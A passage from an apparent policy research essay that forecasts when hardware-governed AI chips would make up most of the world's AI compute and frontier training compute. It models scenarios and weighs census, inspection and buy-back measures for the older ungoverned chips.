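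Governments can impose these features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036. A majority reached in 2032 would come just before the earlier date, but it might not last. If ungoverned manufacturers then began to sell in large volumes, the governed share of the stock would fall and could drop below half again.

### Ånestrand's replacement calculation

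Alvin Ånestrand's *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives the most detailed dates, forecasting wide deployment in 2032–2037 for chips that even a state could not tamper with. Counting from early 2026, Ånestrand starts with the four to eight years he reads CNAS as allowing for development, subtracts about one year for progress since 2024, and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centers. For retrofitted hardware that only shows inspectors signs of tampering, he gives 2029–2033. Drafting the policy first would add about a year to either forecast. He presents these dates as feasible rather than likely.

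Ånestrand's reading of CNAS is hard to reconcile with Ansari's. Ansari reads it as up to four years of development followed by four of deployment, while Ånestrand reads it as up to eight years of development alone. If those eight years already include a rollout, Ånestrand counts the rollout twice in his forecast.

The three to five years for replacement start from a short calculation. Ånestrand assumes that the stock of compute grows 1.65-fold a year and that data centers mostly use chips from the last four years. Beginning with an amount *x*, he looks for the year *y* in which newly added compute equals everything that had accumulated by year four:

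*x* × 1.65<sup>4</sup> = *x* × 1.65<sup>*y*</sup> − *x* × 1.65<sup>4</sup>

The solution is *y* = 5.384, so the replacement takes 5.384 − 4 = 1.384 years. But dividing both sides by *x* × 1.65<sup>4</sup> and rearranging gives

1.65<sup>*y* − 4</sup> = 2

*y* − 4 = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.65 = 1.38 years

The four-year chip life cancels out of the calculation. A life of two or ten years would give the same answer, because 1.38 years is the doubling time of anything that grows 1.65-fold a year. It is also the crossover time with full coverage and no retirements.

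The growth rate is also too low. Ånestrand takes the figure of 1.65 from AI 2027, where it is the yearly growth factor for chip production alone. AI 2027 multiplies it by 1.35 to account for improvements in the chips, and gets 2.25-fold yearly growth in total compute, which is a doubling time of 0.85 years.

Ånestrand widens his result to three to five years because governance features could slow production and because delivery and installation take time. This range is reasonable for what he calls "a large fraction" of the world's compute. At 2.25-fold annual growth, new chips would take 2.8 years to reach 90 percent of the stock, and a gradual production ramp and installation would extend this to about three and a half years. They would become a majority in less than two years, even with those delays. Combined with his development times, this would make governed chips the majority between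 late 2030 and the end of 2034.

### Inputs for a dated forecast

The forecast below combines three start dates, three levels of coverage and the three growth cases. The start date is when governed chips first ship in volume: 1 January 2028, 2030 or 2032. The 2028 date is realistic only for the less secure board module. New circuits on the die could ship by the 2030 date if the decision to build them were made in early 2027. The 2032 date allows for that decision to be made two years later.

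Nvidia alone would provide roughly 60 percent coverage. Coverage would be 90 percent if all four big American designers took part and China made a tenth of the world's new compute. Reaching 100 percent would require China to join.

The growth cases start from 36 million H100e added in 2026 and a stock of 57 million at the end of that year. Yearly additions then grow 2.5-fold, 1.5-fold or 1.1-fold a year. Two older projections suggest the slower case of 1.5 is a little pessimistic. AI 2027 projected that limits on wafer production would cut the growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, or about 1.7-fold growth in compute additions once better chips are included. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that chip output could grow 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year until 2030. With the same improvement per chip, compute additions would grow 1.8-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

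The calculation uses three simplifying assumptions. Coverage rises steadily during the first year, so it averages half its final level that year. Deliveries are spread evenly within each year, and owners retire no chips.

The dates refer to delivered chips, so governed chips would become a majority of working compute somewhat later. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Chips can also wait at a server manufacturer after Nvidia has booked the sale, so three to six months is a cautious allowance for the total delay.

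### One scenario worked in full

In the scenario with a 2030 start, 90 percent coverage and slower growth, the stock at the end of 2029 is 57 + 54 + 81 + 121.5 = 313.5 million H100e, all ungoverned. Coverage averages 45 percent in 2030 and is 90 percent from 2031 on.

| Year | Additions | Governed additions | Governed stock at year's end | Ungoverned stock at year's end | Governed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
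| 2030 | 182 million H100e | 82 million | 82 million | 414 million | 17 percent |
| 2031 | 273 million | 246 million | 328 million | 441 million | 43 percent |
| 2032 | 410 million | 369 million | 697 million | 482 million | 59 percent |

At the end of 2031, governed chips are 113 million H100e behind. During 2032 the industry adds 369 million governed H100e and 41 million ungoverned, which closes the gap at a rate of 328 million a year:

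113 ÷ 328 = 0.34 years

The crossover for all compute therefore comes in early May 2032.

The five largest American developers will have about 46 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2026, or 26 million H100e if the same share applies to all delivered chips. They took about half of new compute in 2026, and the forecast assumes they will take two-thirds from 2027. By the end of 2029 they will have added 171 million H100e, for a total of 197 million, all ungoverned. By the end of 2031 they will have 282 million ungoverned H100e and 219 million governed, which is two-thirds of the governed compute added in 2030 and 2031. The gap of 63 million will then close at 219 million a year, so governed chips will become the majority of these developers' compute in April 2032, three weeks before they become the majority of the world's stock.

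These totals don't determine when governed chips will supply most frontier training compute, because developers choose which chips to train on. For both Hopper and Blackwell, a model from one of the largest training runs done entirely on the new chips came out 21 or 22 months after first shipments. Allowing two years would put the training crossover at the start of 2032. The plausible range runs from spring 2031, if developers move as quickly as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, to the start of 2033, if they first use the new chips to serve customers.

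### The scenario table

Repeating the calculation for every combination gives these dates for all compute.

| First volume shipments | Growth case | 60 percent coverage | 90 percent | 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Continued | June 2030 | May 2029 | April 2029 |
| 2028 | Slower | May 2032 | February 2030 | November 2029 |
| 2028 | Near-stagnant | 2037 | June 2031 | December 2030 |
| 2030 | Continued | June 2032 | May 2031 | April 2031 |
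| 2030 | Slower | September 2034 | May 2032 | February 2032 |
| 2030 | Near-stagnant | 2041 | August 2034 | December 2033 |
| 2032 | Continued | June 2034 | May 2033 | April 2033 |
| 2032 | Slower | November 2036 | June 2034 | March 2034 |
| 2032 | Near-stagnant | 2045 | July 2037 | September 2036 |

The months are useful for comparing scenarios, but the real uncertainty in each date is a year or more.

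The continued case with a 2032 start is hard to believe because it requires the world to install about 500 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2031 alone. The table includes it only for completeness. The three dates for the near-stagnant case at 60 percent coverage are too late because they assume that owners never retire chips from the 2020s. If owners retired 5 percent of chips a year, the 2041 date would move to 2039.

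Growth is more likely to follow a mixture of these cases than any one of them, staying at 2.5-fold in 2027 and falling to 1.5-fold from 2028. With a 2030 start and 90 percent coverage, the forecast date is then April 2032, a month earlier than in the slower case. The difference is small because the 2027 boom enlarges both the old stock and all later deliveries.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that delay enlarges the pool of chips without governance mechanisms. This is true in every growth case. With continued growth, starting two years later postpones the date when governed chips supply a majority of compute by exactly two years, because deliveries have grown as fast as the old stock. In the near-stagnant case, the same delay postpones it by about three years.

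### Does frontier compute cross over first?

Frontier developers' compute has been growing faster than the rest of the industry's, which suggests that governed chips would make up most of their fleets first. That lead in growth can't last until 2030, because if all five developers grew fourfold a year from the end of 2026 while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, they would own all of the world's AI compute by about August 2028.

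Their growth may soon slow. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12, OpenAI's power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025. AI 2027 also assumed less than fourfold growth, with the leading company's compute growing 3.4-fold a year and reaching 20 percent of the world's total by the end of 2027.

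The next table compares the three quantities at 90 percent coverage.

| First volume shipments | Growth case | All compute | Developers' fleets | Most frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Continued | May 2029 | May 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 2028 | Slower | February 2030 | January 2030 | Early 2030 |
| 2028 | Near-stagnant | June 2031 | January 2031 | Early 2030 |
| 2030 | Continued | May 2031 | May 2031 | Early 2032 |
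| 2030 | Slower | May 2032 | April 2032 | Early 2032 |
| 2030 | Near-stagnant | August 2034 | May 2034 | Early 2032 |
| 2032 | Continued | May 2033 | May 2033 | Early 2034 |
| 2032 | Slower | June 2034 | May 2034 | Early 2034 |
| 2032 | Near-stagnant | July 2037 | April 2037 | Early 2034 |

Governed chips become a majority of developers' fleets at most five months before they become a majority of the world's stock. Developers take more than their share of new chips, but they also do so in the years before governed chips arrive, so they start the transition with fleets made up largely of recent ungoverned hardware. If they took 90 percent of new compute from 2027 instead of two-thirds, their lead would grow by only a few weeks in the slower case with a 2030 start.

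The calculation assumes the developers' new chips have the same coverage as the world's new chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* makes a similar assumption, that OpenAI's additions in a given year mirror Nvidia's sales after a delay. It also says OpenAI mostly rents under long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years. A developer could still speed up its turnover by returning old chips as contracts end, though others would keep using those chips. If the five developers returned 15 percent of their chips every year from 2030, governed chips would supply most of their compute by January 2032 instead of April.

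Governed chips reach a majority of frontier training compute before a majority of the world's stock only if growth slows. With continued growth, they make up most of the stock within about 16 months, before developers have finished a very large training run on them. In the near-stagnant case, the stock turns over so slowly that governed chips supply most frontier training compute more than a year before they make up most of the stock. For a start in 2030 and growth near the slower case, the two dates are only months apart, and the uncertainty about first use is large enough to reverse their order.

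A shortage of governed chips is unlikely to delay training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need about 2 million chips, or between 1 and 27 percent of that year's production. With governed chips averaging 45 percent of production in the first year, even the lowest production figure would provide enough of them for one such machine, although its owner would have to get most of them.

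Partial coverage is a bigger problem. The governed share of frontier training compute is the share that comes from new chips multiplied by coverage, the fraction of those chips that are governed. At 90 percent coverage, governed chips supply most of this compute once 56 percent of it comes from new chips. At 60 percent coverage, 83 percent has to come from new chips, which would probably take a year or two longer. This also assumes that the largest runs use each designer's chips in proportion to sales, which may not hold, since Google trains on its own TPUs.

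### The last frontier run on ungoverned chips

Some of the smaller frontier runs would still use ungoverned chips after governed chips had taken over most of the work. Recent designs have typically been used for frontier training until about four years after release. If the last ungoverned design came out a year before the first governed one, the last ungoverned frontier run would be about three years after governed chips began to ship, or around 2033 if they began to ship in 2030. With the same one-year gap, the observed range of lifespans, 2.3 to 4.5 years, gives dates from spring 2031 to mid-2033. The date could be as late as mid-2034 if an ungoverned design came out just before the governed chips.

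That estimate applies if rapid growth continues, because the old designs left frontier training while the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. Slower growth would keep old chips competitive for longer. If the largest sites keep growing at their recent pace of 3.3-fold a year, a site that starts as the largest and never expands will be a tenth the size of the largest after two years. If they grew only 1.6-fold a year, about as fast as the whole stock does around 2030 in the slower case, that would take nearly five years. Developers would still prefer efficient new chips, so old chips would not stay in frontier training for all three extra years. Adding two years moves the estimated date of the last ungoverned run to about 2035.

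| First volume shipments | Continued growth | Slower growth | Near-stagnant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | About 2031 | About 2033 | As late as 2037 |
| 2030 | About 2033 | About 2035 | As late as 2039 |
| 2032 | About 2035 | About 2037 | As late as 2041 |

In the near-stagnant column, the limit arises because owners scrap most chips within ten years of a design's release. These dates apply only to developers who buy from designers that have adopted the features. If a Chinese developer trained one of the ten largest models on Chinese chips outside the rule, there would be no last date.

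Most frontier training could therefore be on governed chips by 2032, but ungoverned frontier runs may remain possible for one to three more years. A regulator who wants to verify that nobody has trained a model above some limit should plan for the end of that period.

### Which inputs move the date most

The next table changes one input at a time from the scenario calculated above, in which governed chips become the majority of all compute in May 2032.

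| Input | Range tested | Change in the date for all compute |
|---|---|---|
| First volume shipments | 2028 to 2032 | 4.3 years |
| Growth of additions | 2.5-fold to 1.1-fold a year | 3.3 years |
| Coverage | 100 to 60 percent | 2.6 years |
| Length of the production ramp | None to two years | 1.2 years |
| Wait for installation | None to six months | 0.5 years |
| Retirement rate | 0 to 10 percent a year | 0.3 years |

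The order depends partly on the ranges used. Coverage would come first if its range extended to 50 percent, because at that level the crossover would never happen. A few companies could also change coverage more abruptly than any other input, for instance if Google declined to take part.

Varying growth shifts the forecast by more than three years, mainly because the range includes near-stagnation. Continued and slower growth give dates one year apart. The retirement rate has the smallest effect, so better data on how long GPUs survive would do little to improve the forecast, except in the near-stagnant case. In that case, retiring 10 percent of chips a year instead of none moves the majority date from August 2034 to mid-2033.

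Public estimates of total H100e could be wrong by half in either direction without changing any date in the tables, provided the error is proportionally the same for the existing stock and for new deliveries. An error in the ratio of stock to new deliveries would affect the dates, as would an error in Nvidia's share of new compute if coverage were close to half.

For frontier training, the start date again has the largest effect, shifting the forecast by about four years across its range. The wait before large runs use new chips, which ranges from 15 months to three years, has the next largest effect. Growth has little effect on the date when governed chips do most of the training, but it can shift the date of the last ungoverned run by several years.

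### What each scenario depends on

All of these dates depend on someone deciding to build governed chips. The table gives a start date and coverage for each of the main routes, assuming slower growth throughout.

| What happens | Start and coverage | Most compute | Most frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone decides in 2027 to build in the features | 2030, 60 percent | September 2034 | About 2034, if at all |
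| A US mandate covers domestic and exported chips, and design work starts in early 2027 | 2030, 90 percent | May 2032 | Early 2032 |
| The same mandate comes two years later | 2032, 90 percent | June 2034 | Early 2034 |
| The US and China agree, and design work starts in early 2029 | 2032, 100 percent | March 2034 | Early 2034 |
| A US rule covers exports only, and designers disable the features at home | Any year, about 25 percent | Never | Probably never |

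Ånestrand gives a probability of about 35 percent that the US and its allies will coordinate on secure chips by 2030, and about 15 percent that there will be a US–China treaty involving hardware mechanisms by then. He describes these estimates as largely intuitive. The 35 percent includes cases where allies coordinate only on development in 2029, and their chips would then ship in volume around 2032. The chance that governed chips ship in 2030 with 90 percent coverage must therefore be well below 35 percent.

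He also gave a 50 percent chance that the US would require location checks on exported chips before 2028. That estimate looks too low now that the Chip Security Act is close to passing, though software checks would satisfy the Act.

A European rule could also affect American developers. Ånestrand estimates about a 25 percent chance that the European Union will require hardware mechanisms before 2029, perhaps as a condition for running AI systems in its market. Firmware alone might satisfy the rule. Even a strict version would apply first to the chips that serve European customers, so developers could keep training on ungoverned chips elsewhere unless the rule also covered how models were trained.

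Companies have some commercial reason to adopt tamper-resistant hardware voluntarily, because it also protects their models from theft. Ånestrand thinks there is about an even chance that such hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about a 15 percent chance if governments do nothing to encourage it. He expects a few data centers to use it for their most sensitive work, which would leave coverage far below a majority.

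CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department encourage voluntary adoption by promising chip firms better access to export markets if they build in specified security features. The department could, for example, relax its licensing policy for lower-risk customers in China. Nvidia would have a strong reason to accept, since export controls have cost it a great deal of revenue. But Congress is moving towards a ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China, which would leave the department with much less to offer. Google and Amazon use most of their chips themselves, so export access would give them little reason to join, and coverage could stay near 60 percent.

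## How much ungoverned compute remains after governed chips are the majority

In the scenario calculated in full above, governed chips become the majority of the world's AI compute in May 2032. Before subtracting chips retired by then, there would still be about 455 million H100e of ungoverned chips, eight times the world's entire stock at the end of 2026.

### The share falls much faster than the quantity

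The ungoverned share falls mainly because the total grows. The quantity falls only when chips fail or owners scrap them.

Suppose every new chip is governed from the start of 2028, and additions grow 2.5-fold in 2027 and 1.5-fold each year after that. The ungoverned stock at the start of 2028 is 147 million H100e. The table shows how it declines if owners retire 2 percent of all chips a year, which is close to the rate of physical failure, or 10 percent, which also allows for scrapping.

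| End of year | Ungoverned stock at 2 percent | Share of all compute | Ungoverned stock at 10 percent | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 147 million H100e | 100 percent | 147 million H100e | 100 percent |
| 2028 | 144 million | 52 percent | 132 million | 49 percent |
| 2029 | 141 million | 30 percent | 119 million | 27 percent |
| 2030 | 138 million | 18 percent | 107 million | 15 percent |
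| 2032 | 133 million | 7 percent | 87 million | 5 percent |

If 2 percent of the old computing power is lost each year, the ungoverned share drops to 7 percent in five years, even though nine-tenths of that computing power still works. By the end of 2037, 120 million ungoverned H100e would be left at the lower loss rate and 51 million at the higher one. The lower figure is still nearly as large as the world's entire stock at the end of 2026.

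The real decline would be less smooth. If owners scrapped most chips six to ten years after a design's release, most of this pool would last into the early 2030s and be gone by about 2037, unless some buyers came to value the chips because they were ungoverned.

If some new chips remain ungoverned, the stock of ungoverned compute could keep growing for years after governed chips become the majority. In the scenario that reaches a majority in May 2032, a tenth of new compute is ungoverned, or 41 million H100e in 2032. Retiring 2 percent of the ungoverned stock that year would remove about 9 million H100e. Retiring 10 percent would remove about 44 million, barely enough to offset the new chips, and a year later the industry would be adding 61 million H100e of ungoverned compute.

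### What 100,000 old chips can do

A small part of this pool is enough for a very large training run. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second. If 100,000 H100e run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35 percent of their peak, they deliver

100,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> = about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The largest training run publicly known in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. So 100,000 H100e could have matched it. That is 0.7 percent of the 15 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted in January 2026, and less than 0.1 percent of the 147 million in the 2028 example.

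GPT-6 Astra has probably since passed Grok 4 in training compute. Its GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100e, which would deliver 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations under the same assumptions. Lower thresholds need far fewer chips. About 16,700 H100e could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, and about 1,700 could reach 10<sup>25</sup>, where the EU's extra duties begin.

Models above any fixed compute threshold also become common quite fast. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Epoch AI's records was Grok 3, from February 2025. On current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, about when the first governed chips might ship. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's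 Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

### Why scattered chips don't add up to one run

The old chips could do fewer of these runs at once than the 1,470 you get by dividing 147 million by 100,000, because the chips in a run have to exchange data at every step. Each group of chips processes part of the data, and the groups then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so chips also have to exchange intermediate results within each step. O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication between chips a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems.

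Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think training the most powerful models of the day across many home computers will probably never be feasible. They are less sure about splitting a run between data centers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that training methods that need less communication would let several smaller sites share a run. If those methods improve, large runs will be able to use more of the old stock than they can now.

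Much of the old stock is already in huge clusters, so no one would need to gather it. A site like Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100e, could deliver eleven times as many operations as the 100,000 chips in the example, and it will keep that ability until its owner sells or replaces the chips. Selling them in small lots would make them much less useful for training, but also much harder to find.

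Running a trained model takes less compute than training it, and one server is often enough. If a developer publishes a model trained on governed chips, other people can run it on ungoverned ones. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance cannot reliably control the hardware needed to run a few copies of a small model, so other policies would have to address that risk.

### Is it enough to govern new chips?

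In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) calls old chips a genuine limitation "but not a fatal one", and argues that governance needs to cover new compute, not all existing compute. The paper cites as precedents the phase-out of leaded petrol and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that ended production of the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Both let people keep using old equipment for years while new products had to meet a stricter standard.

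Phase-outs like that of leaded petrol are poor precedents for some of the AI dangers that people want to prevent. The harm from leaded petrol is roughly proportional to the amount burned, so a 93 percent cut removes most of it. If the danger is a single model, one remaining cluster may be enough to train it. Old chips can also train more capable models as algorithms improve, whereas old cars did not become more harmful each year.

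Aarne and Petrie argue that better algorithms also help developers with the newest chips, who should therefore stay ahead of anyone using old ones. Those developers can then use their stronger models to defend against the weaker ones, for example by finding security flaws first. Aarne and Petrie conclude that governing "the ever-moving frontier" will probably be enough, without enforcing a fixed limit on capabilities forever.

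How quickly old chips fall behind depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continued, a training run of 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would match the largest today, would be a fifth the size of the largest run a year from now and less than 1 percent of the largest in three years. But limits on power and money will probably slow the growth. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than eleven years for the same run to fall below 1 percent of the largest.

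The strongest opposition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They consider the objection that old chips will soon be a small share of the total, and reply that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips".

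By one estimate, the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold every year. If that trend holds, a model that takes 100,000 H100e to train today will take about 33,000 next year, 400 in five years and 15 in eight.

If owners retire 10 percent of the old chips each year, but each remaining chip becomes three times as useful each year for reaching a fixed capability, the pool's ability to reach that capability still grows 2.7-fold a year. Owners would have to retire two-thirds of the chips every year to keep that ability level.

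The threefold figure is an average, and progress may be slower or come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress at once. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters until ordinary home computers became a concern. They doubt that monitoring home computers would be feasible or desirable.

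With continued 2.5-fold growth, introducing governed chips in 2030 instead of 2028 delays their majority by only two years, but it increases the ungoverned stock at the changeover from 147 million H100e to about 935 million. If growth slows to 1.5-fold from 2028, the stock still reaches about 485 million. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider features that owners can add to existing chips especially valuable, and those that need a major redesign less promising.

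Sastry and colleagues identify the key question as whether a policy targets relative or absolute capabilities. Governing new chips works well for relative goals. Two governments checking whether either is pulling ahead need to see the newest and largest training runs, as does a regulator that wants the leading developers to test their best models before release. Within a few years of fast growth, ungoverned chips would be too weak for those runs.

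Governing a majority of chips works badly for permanently banning a particular capability, such as a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Old chips matter more every year for this goal. Some hope that defenders with much better AI could cope. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be far cheaper than any defence, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. Neither side has a measurement that would settle this, and the answer probably differs between cyberattacks and pathogens.

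Gomes's own proposal needs more control over old chips than the argument for tolerating them implies. Its first rule would require a signed record of every training run above a threshold well below the frontier. Old chips can do runs near that threshold for longer than they can do frontier runs, but those without the necessary features wouldn't produce the record.

### Census, inspection and recall

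Aarne and Petrie think governing the frontier will be enough, but they also propose measures for old chips. They suggest a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any registers that governments already keep. Owners would register their data-center chips, and inspectors would make random visits to check that each owner still had them and had not built an undeclared cluster. Manufacturers could also recall some of the chips and fit them with governance hardware, which would reduce the uncontrolled stock as scrapping does, but without destroying useful chips. Scher and colleagues think retrofits could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

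Random checks can be sparse and still catch a large diversion. If inspectors look for a fraction *p* of all registered chips, and *n* chips are missing, then

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Aarne and Petrie use this calculation for testing newly made chips, but it also applies to registered chips. Checking one chip in 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing and a better than 99 percent chance if 5,000 are. The disappearance of 100,000 registered chips would almost certainly be noticed. The main weakness is that these checks can't detect the loss of chips that were never registered.

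Concentrated ownership makes the register much easier to compile. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so those five companies' records would cover most of it. But if they owned the same share of the 147 million H100e in the 2028 example, other owners would still hold 43 million. Even a census that found 99 percent of the total would miss about 1.5 million H100e, enough for fifteen clusters of 100,000 if they were grouped that way. Aarne and Petrie concede that a census could not prove that no government had a secret data center.

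### Consolidation and buy-back

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes further and would require every cluster of more than 16 H100e to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between their machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. The accompanying plan starts with the biggest clusters. The times below assume chips run at half their peak speed.

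| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would reach all but the largest clusters at about the time those clusters could first break the limit. The largest clusters are the easiest to find because their buildings and power lines are visible from space. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 H100e to be difficult to find, but their draft treaty gives states only 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e, which is hard to reconcile with the two years in their plan.

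Owners could keep their chips under this scheme. Large data centers would stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could also buy chips. They would buy broken ones too, at a lower price, so that nobody could repair them later. The draft treats every broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

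Replacing all the old chips, about 147 million H100e, would cost roughly $800 billion at the start of 2028. This is a rough guide to the cost of a buy-back, which Scher and colleagues don't estimate. It starts from the late 2025 price of a B300, about $17,000 per H100e, and assumes that the price of new computing power keeps falling by a factor of 1.6 a year. By the end of 2032, 133 million H100e would be left if 2 percent of the chips were retired each year, and replacing them would cost only about $70 billion. Owners might ask for more if rents stayed high. Waiting would make a buy-back affordable, but five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress would make each chip about 240 times as useful for reaching a fixed capability. A programme aimed at smaller owners, whose chips are hardest to monitor, would make more sense than trying to buy everything.

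Resale works against all of these measures. When a large cloud company that every regulator knows sells its old chips, they go to many smaller owners, and the original sales record no longer shows where they are. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and official approval for every transfer. They also think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so today's records must be wrong about many chips.

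Sastry and colleagues discuss a permanent international register in which every AI chip has a unique identifier. They warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse it, and suggest limiting it to large operators or certain kinds of chips. Such limits would protect private owners, but old chips would drop out of the register as they were sold to smaller buyers.

A census would therefore be cheaper and more complete if governments conducted it before the large batches of chips from 2023 onwards reach the secondhand market around 2030. They can begin without waiting for new chips.
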